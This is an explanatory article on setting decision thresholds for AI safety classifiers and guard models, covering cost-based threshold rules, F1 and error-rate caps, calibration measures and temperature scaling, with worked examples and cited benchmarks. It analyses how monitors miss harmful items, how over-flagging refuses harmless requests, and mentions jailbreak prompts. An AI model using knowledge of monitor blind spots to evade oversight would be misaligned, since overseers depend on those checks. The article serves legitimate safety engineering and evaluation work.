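# Choosing decision thresholds for safety classifiers, and how fairness metrics depend on the decisions

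## What is the difference between a risk score and a decision?

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a prompt, an output or a proposed action is harmful. AI companies use these classifiers with large language models. The literature also calls the classifiers guard models, guardrails, moderators and monitors. A classifier usually bases its judgement on a risk score, a number that is higher for items more likely to be harmful. To turn the score into a decision, someone must set a threshold, at or above which the system flags an item, and choose what happens to flagged items, such as refusal or human review.

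The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical text classifier, which judges both what users write and what the language model answers. One version waits for the complete text, and another scores a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the language model is still writing. Classifiers can also judge actions when a language model works as an agent, running commands or sending data on a user's behalf. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a mode of its coding agent in which a classifier checks shell commands, web fetches and other risky steps before they run, in place of a person clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company made this mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026 and scheduled most of its other Claude apps to follow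 from late October.

### Score, threshold, action

OpenAI's moderation service for software developers illustrates all three steps. For each category of harm, such as harassment or self-harm, it returns a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the input contains it. It also returns a true-or-false field, "flagged", based on a threshold OpenAI chose. A developer who wants a different threshold can ignore the flag and apply one to the scores. The developer then chooses what action to take. OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it to a person for review or intervening with the account behind it, and it advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

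*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the standard notation. An item has visible features *x* and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Its true risk is *r(x)* = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*), the share of harmful items among all those with the same features. The risk score *s(x)* approximates the true risk, sometimes only loosely, and need not lie between 0 and 1. The decision rule is *d(x)* = 1 if *s(x)* ≥ *t*, and 0 otherwise, where *t* is a threshold that the score does not determine.

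Some recent designs apply many thresholds to one set of scores. *PGuard* (2026), a classifier for text and images, flags an item for a category of harm when its score reaches the cut-off for that category. The cut-offs also differ between questions and answers, and between text alone and text with images. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) separates the score from the decision by defining a monitor as a stream of safety signals and a threshold that turns them into a binary judgement. The signals can come from an outside classifier or from inside the language model, and the thresholding step is the same in both cases.

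The action a flag triggers matters as much to the user as the threshold does. Anthropic explains that when auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission. A mistaken flag may therefore delay the user by a few seconds. A mistaken flag that suspends an account does much more harm, even if the score and threshold are the same.

### Why statisticians keep estimation apart from decision

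*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, divides classification into a statistical problem, estimating probabilities, and a decision problem, acting on them. For example, estimating the chance of rain tomorrow is a statistical problem, and choosing whether to take an umbrella is a decision problem. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction, describing estimation as a purely statistical task and decisions as dependent on subjective choices about which outcomes are preferable. Better data can settle a dispute about an estimate, but a company must still decide how many harmless requests it should be willing to refuse in order to stop one harmful one.

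The biostatistician Frank Harrell argues in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) that a model that outputs only a class "usurps the decision maker", because it already has a trade-off between the two kinds of error built in. People differ in how harmful each error is to them, and so in the level of risk at which they would act. A ready-made class therefore suits only those whose trade-off matches the model's. Given a probability, people can weigh the errors themselves. The probability also tells them how likely they are to be wrong, since someone who treats a risk of 0.1 as no risk has a 0.1 chance of error. When the probability is in the middle, the best course may be to gather more information, which a forced yes or no rules out.

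Harrell does accept forced classification where the signal is strong and each item has a single right answer, as in the recognition of printed letters. Some moderation is like this, since nobody needs a probability to judge a plain request for bomb-making instructions. But *ProbGuard* (2026), which estimates risk early in a response, points out that the same opening words can lead to a safe or an unsafe full response, which a discrete label cannot express. People also disagree about complete texts. The Qwen Team added a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's policy.

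### One classifier, four thresholds

An invented example makes the separation concrete. A classifier scores 10,000 requests, and its scores take only five values.

| Risk score | Requests | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |
| 0.10 | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 360 | 9,640 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning they match observed frequencies. For example, 30% of the 200 requests with a score of 0.30 are harmful. Prevalence, the share of all requests that are harmful, is 3.6%. The operator can set the threshold at any of the scores.

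| Threshold | Flagged | Harmful among them | Harmless among them | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 25% | 0.10% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 41.7% | 0.52% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 400 | 210 | 190 | 58.3% | 1.97% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 270 | 730 | 75% | 7.57% | 27% |

At a threshold of 0.3, recall, the share of harmful items that the system flags, is 210 out of 360. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it doesn't flag, 150 out of 360, or 41.7%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 190 out of 9,640. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 210 out of 400.

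The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern mistaken flags, but the false positive rate divides by the number of harmless requests and precision divides by the number of flags. At the threshold where the false positive rate is 1.97%, almost half of all flags are for harmless requests, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 27 to 1.

All four rows come from the same classifier, with the same scores and the same calibration. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the corner where the system flags nothing, passes through the four pairs in the table and ends where the system flags everything. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on this curve, often called an operating point, and doesn't change the curve itself. In a scikit-learn example,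 moving an insurance model's cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.02 changes the class labels but not the probabilities or the curve.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. The example contains 360 × 9,640 = 3,470,400 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in 2,543,700 pairs and the two tie in 846,000, so the AUROC is (2,543,700 + 423,000) / 3,470,400, or about 0.855. Most of the ties are between the 90 harmful and 8,910 harmless requests that all scored 0.01, which no threshold can separate.

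Petersen and colleagues stress that a model can have a good AUROC without good calibration, or good calibration without a good AUROC. If the classifier had given every request a score of 0.036, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 3.6% of requests are harmful, but useless, with an AUROC of 0.5. If it had instead halved all its scores, the order of the requests would not change, and so neither would the AUROC. But the scores would understate the risk by half, and a threshold of 0.3 would flag 200 requests instead of 400.

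The table alone gives no basis for choosing among its four rows. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 catches 60 more harmful requests and flags 40 more harmless ones. Lowering it to 0.3 catches another 60 but flags 140 more harmless requests, and lowering it to 0.1 catches another 60 but flags 540 more. Whether that last change is worthwhile depends on what those 60 harmful requests would lead to and how a flag affects the 540 users with harmless requests. Once someone has stated how bad each kind of error is, a short formula gives the threshold.

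Summary metrics do not solve this problem. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is highest at a threshold of 0.6, where the classifier makes 260 errors in 10,000. But accuracy counts a miss and a false flag as equally bad, and by that standard a system that never flags anything (360 errors) beats a threshold of 0.1 (820 errors). *Classification vs. Prediction* gives a medical example in which a model that declares everybody healthy is right 99.9% of the time, because there are only 1,000 sick patients among a million healthy ones. The usual alternative in research on safety classifiers is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 ignores the harmless items that the system correctly lets through, and in our example it is highest at 0.3, where it is 0.55, against 0.54 at 0.6. Accuracy and F1 therefore lead to different thresholds for the same scores, and a team could adopt either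 threshold without discussing how harmful a miss is.

### Thresholds behind "safe" and "unsafe"

Many guard models print only the word "safe" or the word "unsafe". They contain a threshold all the same. Before a language model prints a word, it computes a raw number, a logit, for each candidate. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, follow earlier work in turning the logits *z* of the two answers back into a score:

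*p*(unsafe) = exp(*z*(unsafe)) / [exp(*z*(unsafe)) + exp(*z*(safe))]

With a logit of 1 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", the score is 0.27. A model that prints only the more likely word will print "safe", and the operator can't tell whether the score was 0.27 or 0.001. This is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5. Ordinary classifiers in scikit-learn hard-code the same threshold, and the library's guide describes such rules as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 flags the same requests as one of 0.6 and misses 58.3% of the harmful ones.

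Training data and prompt wording can also move the cut-off, even when nobody sets a numerical threshold. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data, compared with an even mix, made their model more permissive, so that some borderline items went from "unsafe" to "safe". Their report is inconsistent about the direction, because it later describes a model with extra safe examples as the stricter one, but in both accounts the mix of training data shifted the cut-off. In Claude Code, the first stage of the classifier answers with a single yes or no, and Anthropic's prompt tells it to err on the side of blocking, which has the same effect as a low threshold for blocking.

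The "controversial" label makes part of this choice explicit. Qwen3Guard counts controversial items as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode, which amounts to two thresholds on a three-step scale. On ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts, the biggest version of the model has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another collection, Aegis, it has 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The people who labelled the two collections evidently drew the line in different places. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 over seven collections of English prompts, but that figure uses the better mode for each collection. With one mode throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 that a rival, PolyGuard, has in the same comparison. An operator doesn't have the correct labels for live requests and so can't pick the better mode for each one, which makes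 the lower average the more realistic guide.

FlexGuard, the classifier that Ding and colleagues propose, outputs a score from 0 to 100. An operator sets the flagging threshold at 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate or 60 for loose. The score measures the severity of harm, so an 80 does not mean that 80% of such items are harmful, even though the paper calls the score "calibrated".

Adjusting a threshold helps only to the extent that the scores rank items in a useful order. Ding and colleagues had human annotators check test items sorted into five tiers of severity, and they tuned a separate threshold for each existing classifier at each level of strictness. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts still fell by 19.2% between the strict and the loose setting. Some of that drop would happen with any classifier, because half the test items count as unsafe under the strict definition and only a quarter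 under the loose one, and F1 falls with prevalence even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same. The rest of the drop suggests that a model trained to tell safe from unsafe does not necessarily rank very harmful items above mildly harmful ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

A classifier can also rank inputs well but classify them poorly at its chosen threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a competing model, LLaDA-Guard, found that Qwen3Guard had the best average area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which, like AUROC, covers all thresholds. But Qwen3Guard's F1 was lower than LLaDA-Guard's on two sets of prompts. The paper attributes this to "brittle operating points", meaning that the ranking was good but the cut-off made poor use of it.

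A measure that covers every threshold is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier performs at the threshold in use. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC for each category of its moderation model, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It does not give the threshold that triggers the flag, or the recall and false positive rate at that threshold. A developer who wants to rely on the flag has to measure both rates on their own traffic.

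## Where should the threshold go when the costs of errors are known?

If the scores are calibrated and someone can state how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm (a flag on a harmless item), a short calculation gives the best threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the classic statement of the rule.

### The cost rule

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. An item with a calibrated score of *p* is harmful with probability *p*. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Letting it through has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when (1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to

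*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as *r* false alarms, the threshold is 1 / (1 + *r*). This gives 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad, 0.2 when a miss is as bad as four false alarms, and 0.01 when it is as bad as 99.

In the running example, suppose a miss is as bad as four false alarms, which puts the threshold at 0.2. The lowest score at or above 0.2 is 0.30, so the system flags every request that scores 0.30 or more. Adding up the errors, with each miss counted as four false alarms, confirms that this choice gives the lowest total.

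| Flag from | False alarms | Misses | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 270 | 1,090 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 210 | 890 |
| 0.3 | 190 | 150 | 790 |
| 0.1 | 730 | 90 | 1,090 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 360 | 1,440 |
| Flag everything | 9,640 | 0 | 9,640 |

The operator needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Of the requests that score 0.30, 140 are harmless and 60 are harmful, so flagging them is worthwhile if a miss is at least 140/60, or 2.33, times as bad as a false alarm. For the requests that score 0.10, the ratio must be at least 540/60, or 9. A threshold of 0.3 is therefore best for any ratio between 2.33 and 9, and two managers who put the ratio at 3 and at 8 can agree on it.

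Prevalence does not appear in the formula because a calibrated score already reflects it. Suppose the share of requests that are harmful fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, and nothing else about harmful or harmless requests changed. Requests that the classifier scores at 0.30 would then be harmful only about 17% of the time. The right threshold would still be 0.2, but the scores would need correcting, after which the system should let those requests through. Elkan gives a formula for this correction. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies a similar idea to a filter for malicious documents among those a language model retrieves. The filter multiplies the odds that a document is malicious by a factor between 0.25 and 20, depending on how trustworthy its source is, and keeps the costs the same for every source.

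Correct decisions can have costs and benefits too. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive a more general rule that includes them, and apply it to judges deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. Detention has a cost whether or not the defendant would have committed a crime, so the threshold is the cost of detention divided by the value of preventing a crime. Human review works the same way. If a review costs 1 and stopping a harmful request is worth 5, the threshold is 1/5. Using 1 and 5 as C_FP and C_FN in the simple formula would give 1/6, because that leaves out the time reviewers spend on correct flags. Elkan warns that people easily measure different costs from different baselines, and recommends measuring every benefit and loss relative to the situation before the decision.

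Costs can also vary from item to item. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is at least 15%, but a $1,000 payment when it is at least 4%. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where a low probability of disease can count as high risk if missing the disease would be terrible. For a safety classifier, this is a reason to set a lower threshold for weapons than for insults.

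Adding a second rule to the formula can override the costs used to set the threshold. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the formula to decide which computer security alerts to escalate, but also escalates very uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the threshold. If the scores are calibrated, they already account for the uncertainty, so the extra rule effectively lowers the threshold for those alerts and implies a higher cost of a miss than the operator stated.

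Developers can build the costs into the training data instead. Most learning algorithms use a threshold of 0.5. To give that threshold the effect of 0.2, a developer would keep only a quarter of the harmless examples, which multiplies the odds of harm by four. Likewise, doubling the harmless examples gives it the effect of 0.67. This supports the Qwen Team's first account, that extra safe examples made its model more permissive. But Elkan found that changing the balance of examples has little effect on two standard kinds of classifier, and recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold afterwards.

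### Rules that leave the costs unstated

Several common rules set a threshold without anyone stating how bad each kind of error is. Each rule still implies that one miss is as bad as some number of false alarms, and the running example shows how much that number differs between rules.

| Rule | Flag from | Implied worth of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise accuracy | 0.6 | 1 |
| Allow a false positive rate of at most 1% | 0.6 | 0.67 to 2.33 |
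| Flag at most 200 requests | 0.6 | 0.67 to 2.33 |
| Maximise F1 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Maximise recall minus false positive rate | 0.1 | 27 |
| Miss nothing in the test data | 0.01 | 99 or more |

The Neyman-Pearson rule sets a limit on one error rate and minimises the other. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes the usual version, in which the user chooses a small limit, such as 5%. For a safety classifier, this could mean capping the false positive rate and maximising recall. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, explains that the rule appeals in medicine because some consequences of an error, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify. The limit can apply to either error. A screening programme might insist on detecting 95% of cancers and then keep false alarms as low as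 it can.

With a cap of 1%, the classifier in the example may flag at most 96 harmless requests. A threshold of 0.6 flags 50 and a threshold of 0.3 flags 190, so the operator has to choose 0.6. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, show that under conditions that often hold, minimising one error subject to a limit on another is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of the two, with a weight that depends on how tight the limit is. The cap therefore implies a relative cost for the two errors. An operator who keeps it turns down the move from 0.6 to 0.3, and so treats a miss as worth no more than 2.33 false alarms.

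The relative weight that a cap implies for misses and false alarms also changes with prevalence. If harmful requests became half as common, a cap of 1% would still lead to a threshold of 0.6, because that threshold depends only on the harmless requests. But the operator's choice would make sense as long as a miss was at most about 4.8 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 2.33 times. A company that keeps the same cap for years may therefore change its implied priorities without deciding to.

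A cap on an error rate that holds on the test data can fail on new data. In Huang's simulations, classifiers tuned to detect exactly 95% of cases in their training data detected fewer than that in new data, on average. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) describes a method that ranks the scores of held-out examples and chooses a threshold high enough to keep the false positive rate within its cap with high probability. To be 95% sure of a false positive rate below 1%, a team needs at least 299 held-out harmless items, even if it puts the threshold above all their scores.

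**Capping the number of flags.** If reviewers can check only 200 requests, their time is best spent on the 200 with the highest scores, which puts the threshold at 0.6. When a miss is as bad as four false alarms, the resulting errors are equivalent to 890 false alarms, compared with 790 if the team could review 400 requests. The operator can weigh that reduction of 100 against the cost of hiring. But a team that had room for 1,000 reviews and filled every slot would raise the total to 1,090, so the capacity should be an upper limit and not a target. The weight that a fixed cap implies for a miss also depends on traffic. If the number of requests doubled, the same 200 reviews would cover only those that score 0.90, and the operator would be treating a miss as less serious than one false alarm.

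**Maximising F1.** Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that with calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. F1 is twice the number of harmful items flagged, divided by the number of flags plus the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item with a score of *p* adds 2*p* to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1.

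In the example, the best F1 is 420/760, or 0.553, and the cut-off that achieves it is half that, 0.276. Under the cost rule, this cut-off treats a miss as about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody chose that ratio, which depends on how good the classifier is. It would be 1.2 for a classifier with a best F1 of 0.9, and 9 for one with a best F1 of 0.2. Since F1 is never above 1, the cut-off is never above 0.5, so maximizing F1 is unsuitable when a false alarm is worse than a miss.

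Lipton and colleagues point out two odd consequences of maximising F1. Whether an item is flagged depends on the other items in the batch, so an item with a score of 0.1 can be above the cut-off in one batch and below it in another. And if a classifier is uninformative and gives every item the same score, flagging everything maximises F1. For a safety classifier, this would mean refusing the largest number of harmless requests where the classifier is least informative.

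**Balancing the two rates.** *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which tests guardrail classifiers, uses two more rules. One maximises the Youden index, which is recall minus the false positive rate. For calibrated scores, this means flagging every item whose score is at least the prevalence, here 0.036. The rule then treats a miss as 27 times as bad as a false alarm, because harmless requests are 27 times as common as harmful ones. On test data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, it would treat the two errors as equally bad. The other rule sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that the classifier misses none of them. In the running example, that score is 0.01, and the system would flag all 10,000 requests.

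Putting explicit weights on the error rates is better, but the weights are easy to mistake for costs per item. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe classifiers at Google DeepMind that read a language model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of false positive rates and miss rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for prompts that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. If a team gave the false positive rate ten times the weight of the miss rate, one miss would still count as much as 2.7 false alarms at a prevalence of 3.6%, and as much as 100 at a prevalence of 0.1%.

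### Which moderator is cheapest?

Costs can also guide the choice between classifiers. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful, and compared their costs with this formula:

*R* = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the prevalence, FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. The formula multiplies each rate by the share of items it applies to, so λ compares individual errors rather than error rates.

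Hu's map shows which of the general-purpose models has the lowest error cost for each combination of prevalence and λ. Over most of the map, it is Qwen2.5-32B, which flags 18.6% of harmless items and misses 8.7% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B has the lowest cost where harmful content is rare (5% or less), because it flags only 9.8% of harmless items, although it misses 54.1% of harmful ones. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest miss rate (7.5%), but it has the lowest cost only where harmful content is common and misses have a high cost.

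The advantage of OLMo-2-7B at low prevalence depends on λ. At a prevalence of 5%, its published rates give it a lower cost than Qwen2.5-32B only if a miss counts as less than about 3.7 false alarms. In that range, flagging nothing has an even lower cost. When misses and false alarms are weighted equally, OLMo-2-7B has a cost of 0.120 per item, compared with 0.050 for flagging nothing. On these averages, no combination of prevalence and λ gives OLMo-2-7B a lower cost than both Qwen2.5-32B and flagging nothing.

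Hu tested four dedicated guard models on six of the benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones, while WildGuard flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%. If 5% of items are harmful, the formula gives Llama Guard 3 the lowest expected loss of the four when a miss is as bad as about 1.2 to 6.7 false alarms, and WildGuard the lowest when a miss is worse than that. But WildGuard's training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks, so its measured error rates may be too low.

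These break-even points are unlikely to hold in ordinary use. Some benchmarks contain harmless prompts written to look dangerous, so the false positive rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday traffic. The map also uses fixed yes-or-no answers from each model, but an operator with access to the scores could move each model's threshold before comparing costs. Hu found that all the general-purpose models were overconfident, so the operator would have to correct their scores before using the cost rule.

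### Who decides what an error costs?

The cost rule can be used without putting a price on harm. Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary, and can be wasted time or the severity of an illness. It may still seem absurd to say how many refused chemistry questions are as bad as one useful answer to somebody making a nerve agent. But the operator needs only a rough ratio, as the range from 2.33 to 9 in the example shows, and every threshold implies a ratio even if the operator refuses to name one.

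These replies are convincing for everyday harms such as spam or insults, but less so for catastrophes. If a miss is as bad as a million false alarms, the threshold is about one in a million. The lowest score in the example is 0.01, so the system would flag everything. To avoid this, a classifier would have to distinguish risks of one in a million from risks of one in ten thousand, and a test set of ordinary size can't show whether it does. A cap on false alarms is more practical for catastrophes, because a company can measure the false positive rate on harmless traffic and then catch as many harmful cases as the cap allows. The company should still work out how many false alarms its cap implies are as bad as one miss, and ask whether it would defend that number.

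The rule also assumes that costs add up. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a risk-averse decision maker may prefer a worse average outcome to a small chance of disaster. They add that the value of one decision can depend on others. For example, blocking a dangerous recipe achieves little if the same person already got it through another request.

Another objection is that the company sets the costs, but users bear most of the harm of false alarms. Hu notes that over-flagging silences them. The company may care more about a scandal after a miss than about users who give up on a harmless question. Suppose it decides that a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, but would have said four if it had counted the full harm to users. Its threshold is then 0.09 instead of 0.2, and in the running example it flags 730 harmless requests instead of 190. The company may also give misses too little weight,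 since false alarms lose it customers while the victims of a miss may be strangers to it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel answer a similar worry about banks, whose most profitable lending threshold may not be best for society. They argue that once people have decided how to weigh private and public interests, a threshold rule still gives the best result. This supports the formula but doesn't settle who should do the weighing. A single ratio may also be wrong if errors harm some groups of users more than others. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* treats the ratio as "a governance input", separate from the model, and tries values of 1, 5, 10 and 20. In the running example, those values would produce 200, 400, 1,000 and 1,000 flags. People who would struggle to name a ratio could compare those outcomes, including how many of the flagged requests are harmless.

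## Can a safety classifier's score be read as a probability?

The cost rule works only if scores match observed frequencies. If 10% of the requests that score 0.30 are harmful, a threshold of 0.2 will flag requests that the operator meant to allow. Most classifiers built from language models need a correction before their scores can be used this way, and some give scores that were never meant as probabilities.

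### How a language model produces a score

A guard model's score usually comes from the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe", rescaled to add up to 1. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) reads these probabilities by giving the model the start of an answer, up to the point where the verdict would come. The rescaling changes little, because the two words together had more than 99% of the probability on average in the paper's checks.

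This score is the probability that the model will print "unsafe", which may differ from the probability that the content is harmful. Irrelevant details of the prompt can change the score a lot. Hu asked general-purpose language models to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone, then swapped the letters. On a set of moral judgements, the swap raised OLMo-2-7B's false positive rate from 3% to 73% and lowered its miss rate from 80% to 2%.

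A model can also state its confidence as a number, such as 8 out of 10. This may be the only option for some models, because some companies hide their models' word probabilities. Commercial moderation services return scores, but *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) left these services out of its audit because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

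### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers sort test items into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its items that are actually unsafe. A reliability diagram plots these two values against each other, and a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Studies of guard models usually plot the model's confidence in its own answer, so a risk score of 0.1 becomes 90% confidence in "safe". A model is overconfident if its answers are right less often than its confidence implies.

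The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (items in group / all items) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose a model answers 60 items with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and answers 40 items with 70% confidence and gets 65% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its share of the items gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, usually written as 11% or 0.11.

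A classifier can have a low ECE and still have serious problems when harmful items are rare. The classifier in the running example has an ECE of zero. Halving all its scores would raise its ECE to only 1.8%, because 9,000 of the 10,000 requests would move from 0.01 to 0.005. But the 100 riskiest requests, of which 90 are harmful, would score 0.45, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. The ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

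*Safety Reconstructed* also measures the share of all items that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE in its comparison, at 8.75%. Qwen3Guard, which also ranked items well, had a much higher ECE and made more of these confident errors. But the share of confident errors depends on accuracy as well as calibration. In the running example, the 90 harmful requests that score 0.01 would count as confident errors, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated.

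### How well calibrated are current models?

Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, contains 198 to 200 items from each of seven source benchmarks, with every label converted to "flag" or "do not flag". The sources cover harmful answers, attempts to trick a model, harmless prompts that look dangerous, moral judgements and insults aimed at groups. Two other language models relabelled 150 of the items, and their labels mostly matched Safety-Flag's, though less often for items from Aegis.

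| Model | False positive rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose, seven benchmarks** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8% |
| **Dedicated guards, six benchmarks** | | | |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
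| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 17.8% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| General-purpose average, same six | 32.9% | 18.2% | 20.5% |

The guards are better calibrated than the general-purpose models on average, and all four have lower false positive rates than the general-purpose average. Part of this advantage arises because WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. Without those benchmarks, the guards' average ECE is about 13%, still well below the general-purpose models' 20.5%. ShieldGemma has a high miss rate because its policy covers only four kinds of harm, and the benchmarks contain many others.

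The ECE is a poor guide to which model to use. OLMo-2-7B has almost the lowest ECE of the general-purpose models but misses more than half of the harmful items. Hu therefore also computes the ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. These figures show which way the model errs, but they don't measure calibration reliably. The perfectly calibrated classifier in the running example would have an ECE above 50% on harmful requests alone, because it gives many of them the same low scores as thousands of harmless requests.

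The earlier audit by Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. On prompts, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE, at 14.4%, compared with 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%, far higher than their accuracy justified.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. Llama Guard 2's was 5.8% on responses written by one language model and 39.4% on responses written by another. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard's published calibration will hold for a different product.

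Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on these prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. Overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of that ECE, because it can't add more than the share of wrong answers, and a model with an F1 of 92.8% is wrong on at most 13.4% of items. By the paper's definition of ECE, WildGuard must often have been right with too little confidence. If many of those answers were correct flags, an operator who raised the threshold to 0.9 would lose them.

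Stated confidence looks better calibrated on average but is less useful for setting a strict threshold. In Hu's tests, it had a lower ECE than word probabilities for all six general-purpose models, but it was worse at ranking which answers were likely to be wrong. Chegini and colleagues compared the two kinds of score for QwQ-32B with the false positive rate capped at 1%. Average recall was 30.6% with word probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence, which had zero recall on five of the nine test sets. They attribute this to stated scores being too coarse. If a model assigns a score of 100 to more than 1% of harmless items, the only way to stay within the cap is to flag nothing.

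### Correcting scores with a temperature

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction for overconfidence. It turns the score into log-odds, divides by a single number *T*, the temperature, and turns the result back into a score. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which applies the method to image analysis, writes it as

new score = σ(logit(*p*) / *T*)

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and σ is the reverse operation. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. Developers choose the temperature that makes the new scores fit a set of labelled examples best, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes.

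Hu fitted a temperature for each general-purpose model on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's ECE fell the most, from 19.8% to 3.5%.

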